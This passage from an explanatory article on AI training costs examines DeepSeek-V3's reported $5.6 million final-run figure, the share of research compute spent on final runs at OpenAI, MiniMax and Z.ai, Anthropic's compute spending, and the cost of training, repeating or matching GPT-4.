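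The total doesn't cover everything DeepSeek spent to develop the model. The company stated that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation removes one part of a design to see what it contributes). The total also excludes the cost of developing DeepSeek-V2, from which V3 inherited important parts of its design, and the R1-series model from which it learned some of its reasoning. The price per chip-hour doesn't include the salaries of DeepSeek's researchers.

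DeepSeek explained this beside the figure, but later accounts often left the explanation out. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares the $5.6 million with $50 to $100 million for GPT-4, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with about $100 million for GPT-4o. Neither paper makes clear that the figures it compares cover the same costs. The upper figure for GPT-4 is close to the $90 million that Cottier's group estimated for hardware over the model's whole development. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o's final run used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 to $70 million at 40 per cent utilization and $2 an hour.

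Pricing both final runs the same way gives a fairer comparison. GPT-4 took about six times as much compute as V3, so its final run would cost about $32 million on DeepSeek's chips, at DeepSeek's utilization and price. That makes the gap sixfold instead of up to eighteenfold. GPT-4 was also 21 months older. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, which would reduce the compute needed for a given result 5.7-fold in that time. V3 is more capable than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than this trend, but its low training cost did not break from it.

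Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that OpenAI or Anthropic spend in a year is a worse mistake, because those billions pay for research, many models and serving users. The comparable figure would be DeepSeek's total spending.

### Final runs as a share of research spending

The cost of the final training run understates the cost of developing a model, by an amount that depends on how much other computing the company does. Cottier and colleagues had little evidence about this amount in 2024. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took at least 14 per cent as much compute as the largest one. The smaller versions of BLOOM took about 63 per cent of that project's total compute, or 1.7 times as much as the largest one, and OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final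 run, with a median of 2.2.

Later evidence points to a larger multiple. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on serving users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

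The $5 billion is partly an assumption. News reports based on documents for investors listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and counted $2 billion for research compute. If it was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final training runs would fall from about 10 per cent to 8. If the full research cost was only $1 billion, the share would rise to 12. In both cases, most of the money still went to compute other than final training runs.

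Denain and Wu did the same analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

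MiniMax's higher share depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share is about 12 per cent, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models.

These are shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending. Chips sit idle between experiments and while engineers fix errors, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

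A company's research budget also covers future models and failed ideas, so the results don't mean that a model costs ten times as much as its final run. Analysts have no agreed way to divide that budget among the models a company releases. If DeepSeek had spent the same shares on final runs as MiniMax and Z.ai, V3's $5.6 million would correspond to $25 to $45 million of research compute, but DeepSeek may have divided its spending differently.

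Anthropic's spending seems to follow a similar pattern at a much larger scale. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Even half of the bill would pay for more than thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the rates used above. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so final training runs can account for only a small part of the research bill, unless the few larger models were extremely expensive.

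Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, also breaks down the company's research compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used an estimated 6 per cent and research done by AI itself about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither category separates final runs from experiments, so these figures can't be used to check the estimate for OpenAI. A single week could also be untypical, since a large training run may start or end within it. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements, which would make them more useful if they covered longer periods and listed final runs separately.

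A company's compute bill can triple while its largest training run costs the same as before, so total spending is a poor substitute for the cost of a model when tracking growth. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. Those rates are close to the 3.5-fold growth in training costs, but much of the money goes to serving more users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

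### Why parameter counts don't predict cost

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of training cost, as three open models show. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists their chip-hours. The last column is calculated at $2 per chip-hour for all three, although they were trained on different chips.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
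|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 5 billion | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
| Apertus-70B, a Swiss model | 70 billion | 70 billion | about 6 million (H200) | about $12 million |

Apertus has the fewest total parameters of the three models but cost the most to train, because it uses all of them on each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Active parameters rank the models differently, but they don't determine the cost either. DeepSeek-V3 uses about seven times as many active parameters per token as gpt-oss-120b but cost only a third more.

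Projecting from an older model makes the error larger. At 40 per cent utilization and $2 an hour, GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $440,000 on H100s. If cost rose in proportion to parameters, Apertus, which has two fifths as many, would cost $180,000. The real figure is nearly 70 times higher, mostly because Apertus trained on 50 times as many tokens. A projection from GPT-3's actual cost in 2020 would also reflect the prices of chips that developers no longer use.

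### The cost then, the cost to repeat, and the cost to match

The cost of a model like GPT-4 can mean the cost of the original training run, of repeating that run on today's chips, or of training a new model that performs as well. These costs differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

The 2024 estimate puts OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4 at about $40 million in hardware value and energy. Renting the chips would have cost around $80 million, if the average ratio between the two costing methods holds for GPT-4. The cost at the time is the relevant figure for a history of AI spending, or for asking who could afford to train such a model then.

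Repeating the run today with the same methods would take the same 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 14 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilization. That would cost $28 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $37 million at $2.60. The saving is modest because only hardware and prices have changed, though newer chips would probably increase it. This calculation separates the effect of cheaper computing from the effect of better methods.

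Matching GPT-4's performance costs far less. In December 2024, DeepSeek exceeded it for $5.6 million, counting only the final training run. The $28 million figure falls to about $700,000 by December 2026 if algorithmic efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year from GPT-4's release, and to about $34,000 if it improves sixfold a year. This twentyfold gap comes entirely from disagreement about the rate of algorithmic progress. The $34,000 figure is especially doubtful because some methods save less compute in small runs than in large ones.

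These low costs also depend on research that others have already paid for. A developer that follows the leaders can read their papers, copy designs that work and train on answers from stronger models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu expected such followers to need fewer experiments and so to use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. A developer that had to rediscover the methods would pay much more than the cost of the final run.
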